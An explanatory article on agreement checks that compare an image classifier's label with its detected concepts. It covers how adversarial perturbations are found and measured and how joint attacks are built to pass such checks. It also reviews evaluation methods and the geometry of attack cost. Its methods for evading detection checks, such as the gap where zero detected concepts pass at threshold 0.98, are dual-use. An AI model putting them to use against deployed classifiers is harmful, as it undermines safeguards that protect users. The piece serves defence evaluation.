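# Does Agreement Between a Classifier's Label and Its Concept Evidence Make Adversarial Attacks Harder?

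## What an agreement check is and what an attacker must do to pass it

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that uses a picture's pixel values to assign it one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "bicycle" or "bird". Some models also return a list of features detected in the picture, which can be nameable parts like wheels, wings or a beak, or something harder to name, such as "whatever cats and dogs share". A second program can then compare the features with the label. For example, it accepts the label "bird" if the features include a beak and wings. If they are a saddle, a frame and two wheels instead, the label or the features must be wrong, and the system declines to answer.

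A feature of this kind is a *concept*, and the list of concepts that a model detects in an input is its *concept evidence*. Comparing the label with this evidence is an *agreement check* (called an "explanation-conformity check" in some papers). The check can catch ordinary mistakes. The bolder claim is that an attacker has to falsify both the label and the evidence, which should be much harder than falsifying the label alone.

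### Perturbations, their size and how attackers find them

Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make a neural network return a wrong label with high confidence. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the change is called an adversarial perturbation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) describes the typical case, in which people cannot see the change and still recognise the original class, but the model assigns the class the attacker picked. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, as here, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

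Comparing attacks requires a measure of the distance between the original picture and the altered one, and two are common. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes to all the pixel values. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the format used in the CIFAR-10 collection, holds 3,072 numbers. Changing every number by 0.01 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of about 0.55. Changing only one number, by 0.55, gives about the same L2 norm but an L-infinity norm 55 times as large. A perturbation size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which norm was used and the scale of the pixel values.

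The standard tool for finding perturbations is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives the usual update:

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign( ∇J(x(t), y) ) ]

Here x(t) is the picture after t steps, y is its true label and J is the loss. The gradient ∇J gives, for each pixel value, how the loss would change if that value increased slightly. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so every value moves up or down by the same small step α. The projection Π then moves any value that differs from the original by more than the attacker's limit ε back to that limit. With an L2 limit, the attacker can step along the gradient itself, and the projection shortens the whole change to the permitted length if it is too long.

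In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from random points inside the permitted region and continued each run until the loss levelled off. One experiment used 100,000 starting points per picture. A successful run proves that a perturbation of that size can fool the classifier, but a failed run is much weaker evidence that none can, because the search may have got stuck. The attacker also chooses the loss, so adding a term for the concepts to the term for the label makes PGD search for pictures that change both the label and the concept evidence.

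An attacker's success depends on what the attacker knows. In NIST's taxonomy, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can at most submit pictures and see its answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, and papers use the term for quite different situations. *UNMASK* (Freitas, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines a gray-box attacker as one who has complete access to the classifier but doesn't know it is defended.

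The most important distinction between attacks on an agreement check is whether the attacker knows about the check. A *blind attack* changes the label without accounting for the check, while a *joint attack* changes the label and the concept evidence together so that the result passes. Joint attacks are a type of *adaptive attack*, which is any attack designed with full knowledge of the defence. NIST wants new defences tested against strong adaptive attacks. Past results support this, since researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks and then failed against better ones.

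### Four ways to build the check

An agreement check is a special case of a classifier with a rejection option. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) describes the general form, in which the classifier computes a score for the input, returns the label if the score is at least a threshold t, and returns "don't know" otherwise. In an agreement check, the score measures how well the label and the evidence fit together. Designs differ mainly in where the evidence comes from.

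The design that needs the least computation adds one output layer to an existing network. A classifier turns the picture into a set of internal numbers, and its last layer turns those numbers into a label. In *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2020) attach a second output layer, called a *concept head*, beside the last layer. It takes the same internal numbers and returns a probability for each concept. A concept counts as detected if its probability is above 0.5. In their main experiments, Nanda and colleagues trained only the concept head, on a finished network with all the other layers frozen. One can also train all the layers together on a weighted sum of the label loss and the concept loss.

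A concept is whatever the pictures of some group of classes have in common and the other classes lack. The class labels therefore determine which concepts each picture should show, so nobody has to mark wheels or paws in the training pictures. However, nobody can say what a given concept looks like. The one that cats and dogs share and zebras lack might be paws, the absence of stripes, or some mixture.

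UnMask, which Freitas and colleagues built, uses separate networks for the label and the evidence. The classifier produces the label, and a second network, trained on pictures with outlined object parts, detects parts such as beaks, wheels and hooves. A table lists the parts that belong to each class. The check compares the detected parts with those listed for the classifier's label by computing their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of parts in both sets divided by the number in either. If one minus the similarity reaches a threshold, the system treats the picture as an attack. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a bicycle until the classifier labels it "bird", for which the table lists beak, wing and tail. The second network still detects a wheel, frame and pedals, so the similarity is zero. If it had detected a wing, tail and wheel, two of the four distinct parts would match,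 and whether the system treated the picture as an attack would depend on whether the threshold was above 0.5.

When an image can have several labels at once, the labels can serve as evidence for each other. In *Can Domain Knowledge Alleviate Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers?*, Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues (2020) write the relations among classes as rules in first-order logic. In the published version, *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers*, the classifier learns to satisfy these rules during training and can then reject an input whose predictions contradict them. *Multi-concept adversarial attacks* (2021) notes that this sort of defence needs super-classes, broad categories above the narrow ones, to build the rejection rules.

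Mahmood and Elhamifar (2022), in *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency*, take their label hierarchy from WordNet, a lexical database of English that puts "vehicle" above "wheeled vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" above "bicycle". They require that whenever a parent label is present, at least one of its children is too. They also list a second condition, but it is logically equivalent to the first. Their example of a suspicious output, a bicycle without a wheeled vehicle, breaks the converse rule, that a child label requires its parent, so a working check would presumably need both rules. A local check tests only the part of the hierarchy around one label, and a global check tests all of it.

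The number of labels an attacker must change under such rules depends on the scene. To remove the label "bicycle" from a street scene with no other vehicle, the attacker must also remove "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle". If a motor vehicle is also in view, those two labels can stay.

A *concept bottleneck model* maps the picture to concepts and then computes the label from the concepts alone, so it has no separate comparison step. If f produces the concepts and g the label, the prediction is g(f(x)). Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, trace the design to Koh and colleagues (2020). Training minimises the label loss plus the concept loss weighted by λ. In the survey's example, the model grades a knee X-ray from signs that doctors look for, such as the state of the joint space.

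If g receives strict yes-or-no concepts, the label cannot change unless at least one concept flips, so agreement is built in. Agreement is looser if g receives graded values, because a concept can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 and still count as present while the label changes. Sinha and Zhang also describe *concept leakage*, in which the concept values carry information about the picture beyond the concepts they stand for. A bottleneck has no redundancy unless its designers add it. If a single concept separates two classes, flipping it changes the label, and the evidence then fits the new label.

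### The acceptance rule and the class codes

Nanda and colleagues give every class a *class code*, the pattern of present and absent concepts that its pictures should show. Suppose there are M concepts. Write c(i) = 1 if concept i belongs to the predicted class and 0 if it does not, and ĉ(i) = 1 if the concept head detects concept i in the picture and 0 if it does not. The check accepts the prediction if

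(number of concepts with ĉ(i) = c(i)) / M ≥ t.

An unexpected concept counts against a prediction as much as a missing one. Raising t makes the check stricter and lowers its *coverage*, the share of unaltered inputs whose predictions it accepts.

For K classes one could define a concept for every possible group of classes, 2^K − 1 in all. That makes seven concepts for three classes and about 10^30 for a hundred, so Nanda and colleagues kept only those that belong to exactly two classes, one concept per pair. With cats, dogs and zebras there are three:

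| Class | shared by cat and dog | shared by cat and zebra | shared by dog and zebra | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 110 |
| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| zebra | 0 | 1 | 1 | 011 |

An attacker changes the cat code to the dog code by switching off "shared by cat and zebra" and switching on "shared by dog and zebra". The concept shared by cats and dogs stays on, so the change takes two flips, as it does for any other pair of classes in the table.

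The number of concepts an attacker must flip grows with the number of classes. Ten classes make 45 pairs, with one concept per pair, so each class has nine concepts. Any two classes share one concept, so changing the label from one to the other means switching eight concepts off and eight on, for a total of 16 flips. For K classes, the total is 2(K − 2). If an attack changes only the label, 29 of the 45 concepts still match, a share of 0.64. Nanda and colleagues set t to 1.0 for their two ten-class collections, CIFAR-10 and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, so an attacker must make all 16 flips without changing the other 29 concepts. At that threshold, only ten of the roughly 35 trillion possible patterns of 45 concepts are acceptable, one for each label.

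The number of flips depends on the choice of concepts. Nanda and colleagues also tried one concept for every group of three classes, which makes 120 concepts for ten classes. Each class then has 36 concepts and shares eight with any other class, so changing one class's code into another's takes 56 flips. The scheme resembles error-correcting output codes, an older technique that gives each class a redundant string of bits, but Nanda and colleagues say theirs differs by having a built-in option to reject.

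The arithmetic is less favourable to the defender with a hundred classes. For CIFAR-100, Nanda and colleagues lowered t to 0.98 to keep a reasonable number of predictions. There are 4,950 pairs of classes (their appendix prints 4,095, apparently a slip), and two class codes differ in 196 places. A threshold of 0.98 tolerates 99 mismatches, so 97 flips are enough. All 97 can be removals, so an attacker can pass by switching off concepts of the old class without adding any of the new one. If the head detects no concepts at all in a picture, the result differs from every class code in exactly 99 places. That is a match of exactly 0.98, so the rule as written accepts the picture under any label. The ten-class checks don't have this gap because they set t to 1.0.

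### What an attack can change

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, sort attacks by whether they move the label, the explanation or both. They have a human judge in mind, but the sorting carries over to an automatic check. Take a picture of a cat, the three-concept codes above and a threshold of 1.0:

| What the attack moves | Label | Detected concepts | Positions that match | Outcome |
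|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | cat | 110 | 3 of 3 | accepted |
| the label alone | dog | 110 | 1 of 3 | rejected |
| the evidence alone | cat | 101 | 1 of 3 | rejected |
| both, consistently | dog | 101 | 3 of 3 | accepted |
| both, but to different classes | dog | 011 | 1 of 3 | rejected |

A blind attack tries to change only the label, which is the case the check is meant to catch. The attack can still pass when the same evidence fits two classes. Vadillo and colleagues call such evidence ambiguous and see it as a way to mislead even an expert. Pairwise codes with t set to 1.0 rule this out because no two classes have the same code. A table of body parts may not rule it out. In UnMask's table, for example, cats and dogs both have ears, eyes, a nose and paws.

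An attack that changes only the evidence, leaving the correct label in place, makes a system with an agreement check refuse a correct answer. Without a check, the attack misleads anyone who reads the evidence. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a model that rightly turns down a loan applicant but states the wrong reason, so the applicant cannot correct the real deficiency. Sinha and Zhang describe attacks on concept bottleneck models that remove a concept, introduce one, or do both without changing the label.

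If the attack moves both the label and the concept evidence to the same wrong class, the check accepts the error, and the evidence now supports it. Vadillo and colleagues regard this as the most direct extension of the adversarial example to models that explain their predictions. A joint attack aims for this outcome, but a blind attack might also reach it by luck, because a change that pushes the internal numbers towards "dog" may move the concepts the same way. If the label and evidence move to different classes, the attacker has changed both but achieved only a refusal.

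### The claim and the intuition behind it

Freitas and colleagues argue that an attacker may be able to change a label with subtle changes to the pixels, but will find it much harder to manipulate all the image's features at the same time. To pass off a bicycle as a bird, the attacker has to change the label and also turn the wheel, seat and handlebar into bird features. In the ten-class scheme of Nanda and colleagues, a single perturbation must flip 16 concepts and keep 29 from flipping.

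The second part of the argument is about which features a perturbation can shift. Freitas and colleagues use a distinction from earlier work on adversarial examples between useful and robust features. A feature is useful if it correlates with the true label on average, and robust if it still does so after the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Training for accuracy rewards any useful feature, whether or not it is robust, so an ordinary classifier comes to depend partly on patterns that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Object parts that people recognise are supposed to be robust. If so, a small perturbation will change the label but not the detection of the wheel, which will take a much larger perturbation to remove. This argument needs only one concept that is hard to flip, whereas the counting argument works even if each concept is easy to flip, provided the flips add up.

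Nanda and colleagues make the central empirical claim that attacks on predictions that pass their check are significantly harder, and in many cases impractical. They report that, on both ten-class datasets, joint attacks on the label and the concept evidence needed L2 perturbations more than ten times as large as attacks on the label alone.

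## How attack strength is measured when a prediction can be rejected

The factor of ten is the ratio between the mean L2 size of the joint perturbations and that of the label-only perturbations. Its meaning depends on how well each attack searched, which pictures went into each average, and how often the check rejects ordinary pictures.

### Distance and success rate

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives two common definitions of robustness. The first sets a limit ε on the perturbation size and measures how badly the classifier does on the worst picture within that limit. In practice, researchers usually report a success rate, the share of pictures for which an attack finds a wrong label within ε. The second has no limit and measures the distance from each picture to the nearest one that fools the classifier, then takes the mean or median over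 the test pictures.

For a picture x with true label y, the distance needed to change the label is

d_label(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which label(x′) ≠ y.

An agreement check adds a condition:

d_joint(x) = the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ for which label(x′) ≠ y and the check accepts x′.

Any x′ that meets both conditions also meets the label condition, so d_joint(x) is at least d_label(x). The dispute is about how much larger it is.

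Carlini and colleagues point out that computing such minima exactly is usually intractable. An attack finds a picture that works, but not necessarily the closest one. If it finds one at distance 5, there might be another at distance 3. The distance an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance needed. For the same reason, a measured success rate is a lower bound on what the best possible attack would achieve.

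A ratio of two upper bounds can be higher or lower than the true ratio. Suppose a joint attack finds a distance of 5 where 2 would be enough, and a label-only attack finds 0.5 where 0.4 would be enough. The reported ratio is 10, but the true ratio is 5. Researchers have spent years improving label-only attacks, whereas a joint attack is often written for a single paper. The joint distance is therefore probably overestimated by a larger factor, which makes a published ratio more likely to be too high than too low.

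The reported distance also depends on the type of attack. PGD with a limit of 8 searches for any successful picture within that limit, whether or not it is close to the original. Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over the limit for each picture to find the smallest one at which the attack still works. Without such a search, the reported distance partly reflects the limit and step size the researcher chose.

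### Success rates and coverage

Let I be the number of pictures attacked, S the number whose label the attack changes, and R the number of those S pictures that the check rejects. Three rates follow:

naive success rate = S / I

detection rate = R / S

joint success rate = (S − R) / I

The joint success rate equals the naive success rate times one minus the detection rate. Mahmood and Elhamifar compute the same quantities for multi-label attacks, counting the successes that remain after consistency verification.

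If a blind attack changes the labels of 990 out of 1,000 correctly classified pictures, and the check rejects 970 of those 990, the naive success rate is 99%. The detection rate is 970/990, or about 98%, and the joint success rate is 20/1,000, or 2%. The same experiment can therefore make the system look defenceless if a paper reports only the naive rate, or nearly safe if it reports only the detection rate.

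These rates alone don't show whether the check can tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. Readers also need to know how often it rejects unaltered pictures. A check that ignored the picture and rejected 98% of all predictions at random would also have a detection rate of about 98% and a joint success rate of about 2% against the same attack. But its coverage would be only 2%, whereas a useful check's might be 90%.

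Coverage also affects which pictures belong in the test. If the check accepts 900 of 1,000 pictures before the attack, it rejects the other 100. Counting those 100 as successes for the defence would credit the check with protecting answers that the system never gave. A researcher can leave them out, or keep them in because an attack might turn a rejection into an accepted error. Either choice is defensible if the paper states it.

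For defences that can refuse to answer, Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy on unaltered pictures and drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows the trade-off as the rejection threshold t changes. The curve is easy to draw for a blind attack, because its pictures don't depend on t. A joint attack is designed for a particular t, so the researcher has to rerun it for each point on the curve.

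### What a mean distance can hide

Suppose someone runs a joint attack on the same 1,000 pictures with five different L2 limits. Each picture where the attack succeeds needs a distance of exactly 0.5, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and a label-only attack needs 0.25 on average. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| L2 limit | Pictures solved | Joint success rate | Mean distance over solved pictures | Ratio to the label-only mean |
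|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 10% | 0.50 | 2 |
| 1 | 250 | 25% | 0.80 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 400 | 40% | 1.25 | 5 |
| 4 | 550 | 55% | 2.00 | 8 |
| 8 | 600 | 60% | 2.50 | 10 |

Every row uses the same classifier, check and pictures. Raising the limit lets the attack succeed on harder pictures, which raises the mean distance. Someone who saw only the mean distances would conclude that the attack in the top row was the strongest, although it failed on 900 pictures. The mean distance needed to pass the check appears to be anything from 2 to 10 times the distance needed to change the label, depending on a limit that the researcher picked.

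The means leave out the 400 pictures that the attack never solved. If those pictures are harder to attack, the mean of 2.50 is too low for the whole set. One remedy is to take the median over all 1,000 pictures, treating every unsolved picture as farther away than any solved one. The median here is 4 whether the limit is 4 or 8. With a limit of 2 or less, the attack solves fewer than half the pictures, so the median can only be reported as "more than the limit".

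The 400 failures may also mean that the attack is poor. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed eventually, if only by replacing the picture with a real one from another class. They add that an L-infinity change of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any picture solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing at that size. An agreement check can reject the grey picture, so the second argument doesn't apply to it. The first still holds, as long as the check accepts at least one correctly labelled picture from another class. On CIFAR-10, such a picture is never more than √3,072, or about 55, away in L2 distance. If the joint success rate stayed at 60% as the limit rose to that distance, the search would be missing successful attacks that exist.

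Even with no failures, a few pictures can dominate a mean. Suppose the label-only distance is 0.5 for each of ten pictures, while the joint distance is 1 for nine of them and 41 for the tenth. The mean joint distance is 5, so the ratio of the means is 10. But passing the check only doubles the distance for nine of the ten pictures, so the median of the individual ratios, which is 2, describes the typical case much better. A similar skew may affect the CIFAR-10 results that Nanda and colleagues report, where the joint distances have a spread larger than their mean. Distances can't be negative, so if that spread is a standard deviation, there must be a long tail of very large values.

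Carlini and colleagues consider a curve of success rate against perturbation size the most useful plot. For attacks with no limit on perturbation size, they consider the mean or median size the most useful single number. To evaluate an agreement check, one would want two such curves over the same pictures, one for attacks that change the label and one for attacks that also pass the check.

### Pixel scales and human eyes

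Multiplying every pixel value by a constant multiplies an L2 distance by the same constant, so a distance of 5 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1,275 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Many classifiers rescale their inputs by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. Only the division changes the distances between inputs. Nanda and colleagues divide by 0.5 for CIFAR-10, which doubles every distance, and by 0.3081 for Fashion-MNIST, which makes every distance about 3.2 times as large. They don't state whether they measured their L2 distances before or after rescaling, so it is hard to judge from those distances how visible the perturbations are. The ratio between joint and label-only distances is the same either way, provided both use the same scale.

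Dividing the L2 distance by the square root of the number of pixel values gives a typical change per value (strictly, the root mean square):

typical change = L2 / √n

For CIFAR-10, √n is about 55.4, so an L2 distance of 5 on the 0-to-1 scale means a typical change of 0.09, or 23 of the 255 brightness steps. If the 5 was measured after rescaling, the typical change is half that. A Fashion-MNIST picture has only 784 values, so the same distance on the 0-to-1 scale means a typical change of 0.18, twice the CIFAR-10 figure.

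The conversion also allows a rough comparison between norms, because the largest change can't be smaller than the typical one. On CIFAR-10, an L2 distance of 5 therefore corresponds to an L-infinity change of at least 0.09, nearly three times 8/255, a common limit in tests on that dataset.

None of these measures shows whether a person would notice the change. The same typical change can be faint noise spread over the whole picture or a bright patch in one corner. Surveys test this directly, and Nanda and colleagues ran some that asked people whether pictures had been altered. If half the pictures are altered and viewers are right half the time, they are doing no better than guessing. A higher score shows that people can see some difference, whatever the norm or pixel scale.

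The wording of the question matters because viewers can notice that a picture of a cat has been altered and still see a cat. An attack that leaves visible noise can still do damage if nobody looks at the pictures. It would also help to ask viewers what each picture shows, because if they now see a dog, the label "dog" is arguably correct. A survey can only test the perturbations that a particular attack produced, so a better attack might find ones that are harder to see.

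### Telling a strong defence from a weak attack

A failed attack proves little, so much of the published advice is about checking the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues, like NIST, call for adaptive attacks, and they see no justification for testing only against attackers who don't know about the defence. By that standard, limiting the blind attack above to a 2% joint success rate is the minimum expected of the check, and the joint attack is the real test.

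They also recommend several sanity tests. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate; if it does, the attack had not finished. Raising the limit should never lower the success rate. Random search and other methods that don't use gradients should rarely succeed where a gradient attack fails. A picture should count as broken if any of the attacks broke it. In the running example, the 20 pictures on which the blind attack passed the check by luck therefore count as broken. If the joint attack fails on one of them at the same limit, the failure shows a weakness in the attack, because a successful perturbation is already known.

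In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a classifier gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss is almost zero, and rounding in the computer can make it exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a constant can make the same attack work without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

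Their version of PGD, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and halves the step size when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far. They also propose a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the outputs:

DLR = −(z_y − z_rival) / (z_1 − z_3)

Here z_y is the raw output for the correct label, z_rival is the highest output for any other label, and z_1 and z_3 are the highest and third-highest outputs overall. Multiplying all the outputs by 1,000 does not change the result. In a comparison of losses across 43 models with an L-infinity limit, the best standard version of PGD left an average robust accuracy (the share of test pictures that withstand the attack) of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. Auto-PGD with DLR lowered it to 48.53%, so most of the improvement came from changing the loss.

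Croce and Hein built AutoAttack by combining Auto-PGD under both losses with two existing attacks, one of which uses no gradients. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. It falls short of a minimal test for an agreement check, because in its standard form it works on the label outputs alone and is therefore a blind attack.

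Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turn the diagnosis into six automatic tests:

| Warning sign | What it means for an attack |
|---|---|
| unavailable gradients | the gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it |
| unstable predictions | the loss jumps around under tiny changes to the picture |
| silent success | the search found a successful picture but returned a later, unsuccessful one |
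| incomplete optimisation | the loss was still improving when the search stopped |
| transfer failure | the picture fools the simplified model under attack but not the full system |
| unconstrained attack failure | the attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation |

Transfer failure occurs when the check catches a blind attack, which the attacker has in effect optimised against a copy of the system without the check. Silent success is a particular risk for joint attacks on the strict ten-class checks. These checks reject a picture for a single wrong concept, so the search can reach an acceptable picture and lose it on the next step.

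Two of the defences that Pintor and colleagues retested can reject inputs, and both had looked strong because the original attacks were weak. Using 100 test pictures for each, they first repeated the original evaluations and found robust accuracies of 77% and 75%. They then used more steps and made better use of the gradients, and for one defence they also used a loss that kept the search out of the rejection region. Robust accuracy fell to 1% and 3%. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss reduced it to 3% and 2%, but with the DLR loss only to 68% and 20%. The success of a standard attack against a system that rejects inputs can therefore depend heavily on the loss. Pintor and colleagues also caution that an evaluation with no warning signs may still miss a stronger attack.

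A more direct way to test an attack is to give it a problem with a known solution. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) keep a classifier's internal layers but replace its last layer with one that has only two outputs. They train this layer to separate slightly altered versions of a picture from versions altered by the full permitted amount. The new classifier therefore has adversarial examples within the limit, and an attack that can't find one is too weak to support any claim about the original classifier. The evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test.

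For systems with a detector, Zimmermann and colleagues plant only examples that the detector accepts. An attack that doesn't account for the detector might still pass this test, because the detector may reject very little in the new problem. They add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find an example that the detector rejects. An adequate attack must pass both. The tests would have to be adapted for an agreement check, because the two new outputs have no class codes to compare with the concepts. One could plant a picture with a wrong label and concepts that match it, and see whether the joint attack finds it.

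## What theory says about the extra cost of moving the evidence too

The distance an agreement check adds to an attack depends on how far the input is from the concept boundaries, and on whether the pixel changes that flip the concepts help or hinder flipping the label. Simple geometry gives the size of both effects.

### Two flat boundaries

Very close to a given picture, a network's outputs change almost in proportion to changes in the pixel values, so we can treat the surface where the label changes and the surface where a concept flips as flat. Let a be the L2 distance from the picture to the label boundary, b the distance to the concept boundary, and θ the angle between the directions that lead straight to them. If θ is near 0°, the change that fools the label also moves the picture towards the concept boundary. If θ is near 180°, moving straight towards one boundary moves the picture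 away from the other.

Only movement in the plane of those two directions helps the attacker, so two coordinates are enough. Let s be the distance moved straight towards the label boundary, and t the distance moved at right angles to that, on the side where the concept boundary lies. The attacker wants the smallest √(s² + t²) for which

s ≥ a and s·cos θ + t·sin θ ≥ b.

There are three cases:

- If b ≤ a·cos θ, going straight to the label boundary flips the concept on the way. The joint cost is a, and the check adds nothing. A blind attack passes by luck in this case.
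- If a ≤ b·cos θ, going straight to the concept boundary changes the label on the way, and the joint cost is b.
- Otherwise the cheapest perturbation ends where the two boundaries meet. There s = a and t = (b − a·cos θ)/sin θ, so the joint cost is √[(a² + b² − 2ab·cos θ) / sin² θ].

Suppose both boundaries are 0.3 away:

| Angle θ | Joint cost | Multiple of the label-only cost |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.35 | 1.2 |
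| 90° | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| 150° | 1.16 | 3.9 |
| 170° | 3.4 | 11.5 |

If one concept is as far from its decision boundary as the label is, and the directions that change them are unrelated and so at right angles, the attacker needs a perturbation 41% larger than one that changes only the label. The perturbation must be ten times as large only when the angle reaches about 168.5°, where the two changes almost cancel.

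A distant concept boundary can make an attack as hard as opposing directions do. With θ at 90° and the concept boundary at 3 instead of 0.3, an attacker must move just over 3 to change both the label and the concept, again about ten times the distance needed to change the label alone. Nearly all of that distance is needed to change the concept. A check like this is strong because the concept is hard to flip, which is the argument Freitas and colleagues make about wheels and beaks. Having to change the label at the same time adds almost nothing to the distance.

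### Seventeen requirements

In the ten-class scheme with pairwise concepts, an attacker has to change the label and flip 16 concepts, which makes 17 requirements. If all 17 directions are perpendicular, the joint distance is the square root of the sum of the squared distances, by Pythagoras' theorem. If every boundary is at distance a, the joint distance is a·√17, or about 4.1a. The other 29 concepts must stay as they are. This adds no distance if their directions are also perpendicular to the rest, and otherwise it can only increase the distance.

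Right angles are a sensible starting assumption for unrelated concepts, because in a space of 3,072 pixel values the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero. Under that assumption, a count of 17 by itself makes the required perturbation only about four times larger. The twelve- and seventeen-fold increases that Nanda and colleagues report need further explanation, which could be distant concept boundaries, opposed directions or an inefficient attack.

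If the directions are perpendicular and all 16 concept boundaries are equally far away, they need to be only 3.0 times as far away as the label boundary for a twelve-fold increase, and 4.2 times for a seventeen-fold increase.

The directions would not have to be very opposed either, which is less obvious. Suppose there are n requirements at distance a and every pair of directions has the same cosine c. By symmetry the best perturbation points along the sum of all the directions, and its length works out as

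joint cost = a · √[ n / (1 + (n − 1)c) ].

| Cosine between each pair | Angle | Cost of 17 requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.4a |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | 2.6a |
| 0 | 90° | 4.1a |
| −0.05 | 92.9° | 9.2a |
| −0.055 | 93.2° | 11.9a |

An angle of 93° would barely matter with two requirements, but it matters with 17. Moving one unit towards one boundary moves the input 0.055 units away from each of the other 16, and those losses add up to 0.88. However, a cosine of −0.055 for every pair is far too consistent to be chance, so the concepts would have to conflict systematically.

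Some of the requirements probably conflict. To turn a cat into a dog, the attacker must switch off "shared by cat and zebra" and switch on "shared by dog and zebra". If both concepts respond to zebra-like features, the first change calls for fewer of those features and the second for more. But removing cat-like features helps to switch off all eight unwanted cat concepts, and adding dog-like features helps to switch on all eight dog concepts. In an idealised version, each class has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, and each concept responds equally to its two classes and to nothing else. The attacker can then leave the zebra-like features alone and swap cat-like features for dog-like ones. If all 17 boundaries are at distance a, a move of length exactly 2a meets every requirement without disturbing the other 29 concepts. Real concept heads don't fit this pattern so neatly, but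 the example shows that the codes of two classes can differ in many concepts even when a short move is enough to change one into the other.

The remaining possible explanation is the attack itself, since a weak search can also inflate the ratio. Anyone with access to the network could check this by computing the gradients of the label and concept outputs at a picture, then solving the same small geometry problem with the real distances and angles. If the resulting distance were far below the one the attack found, a weak search would be the first thing to suspect.

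### Where the flat picture stops working

Even then the answer would be only a guide. A gradient describes the outputs at the picture, and boundaries that look flat over a distance of 0.3 may bend considerably by 3.4. The approximation is therefore least reliable for the large factors in both tables. The true distance can be larger or smaller than the formula gives, because PGD can follow a boundary that bends in its favour but can also get stuck where the formula predicts an easy path.

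The flat model would be plainly wrong in the extreme case where every pair of the 17 directions had a cosine of −1/16, an angle of 93.6°. Under that model the directions would cancel completely, and no perturbation of any size could pass. But a real photograph of a dog, correctly labelled and accepted, does pass, so the network's outputs must curve somewhere between the cat and the dog.

The size of the extra change also depends on the norm. Suppose 17 requirements depend on 17 separate patches of the picture, and each alone needs a change of the same size. Under the L2 norm, meeting all of them takes a change √17 times as large as meeting one, because their directions are perpendicular. Under the L-infinity norm, meeting all of them takes no larger a change than meeting one, because an attacker can change all 17 patches at once without increasing the norm.

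### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

The geometric analysis starts from one network and calculates how much a check adds. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, starts instead from the finished system and works out what else would have to be true if it were as robust as claimed. His result applies to any system that can refuse an input, including one with an agreement check, and to any measure of perturbation size that is a proper distance.

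He calls such a system a detector. It is robust on a picture x at distance ε if it labels the unaltered x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε. A detector that rejects everything is therefore not robust on any picture. An ordinary classifier cannot reject, so it is robust at ε only if it labels every version within ε correctly.

Tramèr proves that anyone who has a detector robust at distance ε can build a classifier robust at distance ε/2, on at least the same share of pictures. The new classifier receives a picture x̂, possibly altered, and works as follows:

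1. Run the detector on x̂. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search for any picture x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and output the label of x′.
3. If there is no such picture, output a random label.

To see why this works, suppose a detector is robust at distance 1 on a cat picture x, and an attacker moves x by at most 0.5 to reach x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within 1 of x. If it rejects x̂, the search must find an accepted picture, because the detector accepts x, which is within 0.5 of x̂. Any picture x′ that the search finds is at most 0.5 from x̂, and therefore at most 1 from x. The detector correctly labels everything it accepts within that distance, so it labels x′ "cat".

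Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. So if an agreement check holds up against every perturbation within ε, it is also possible to classify inputs correctly under perturbations within ε/2.

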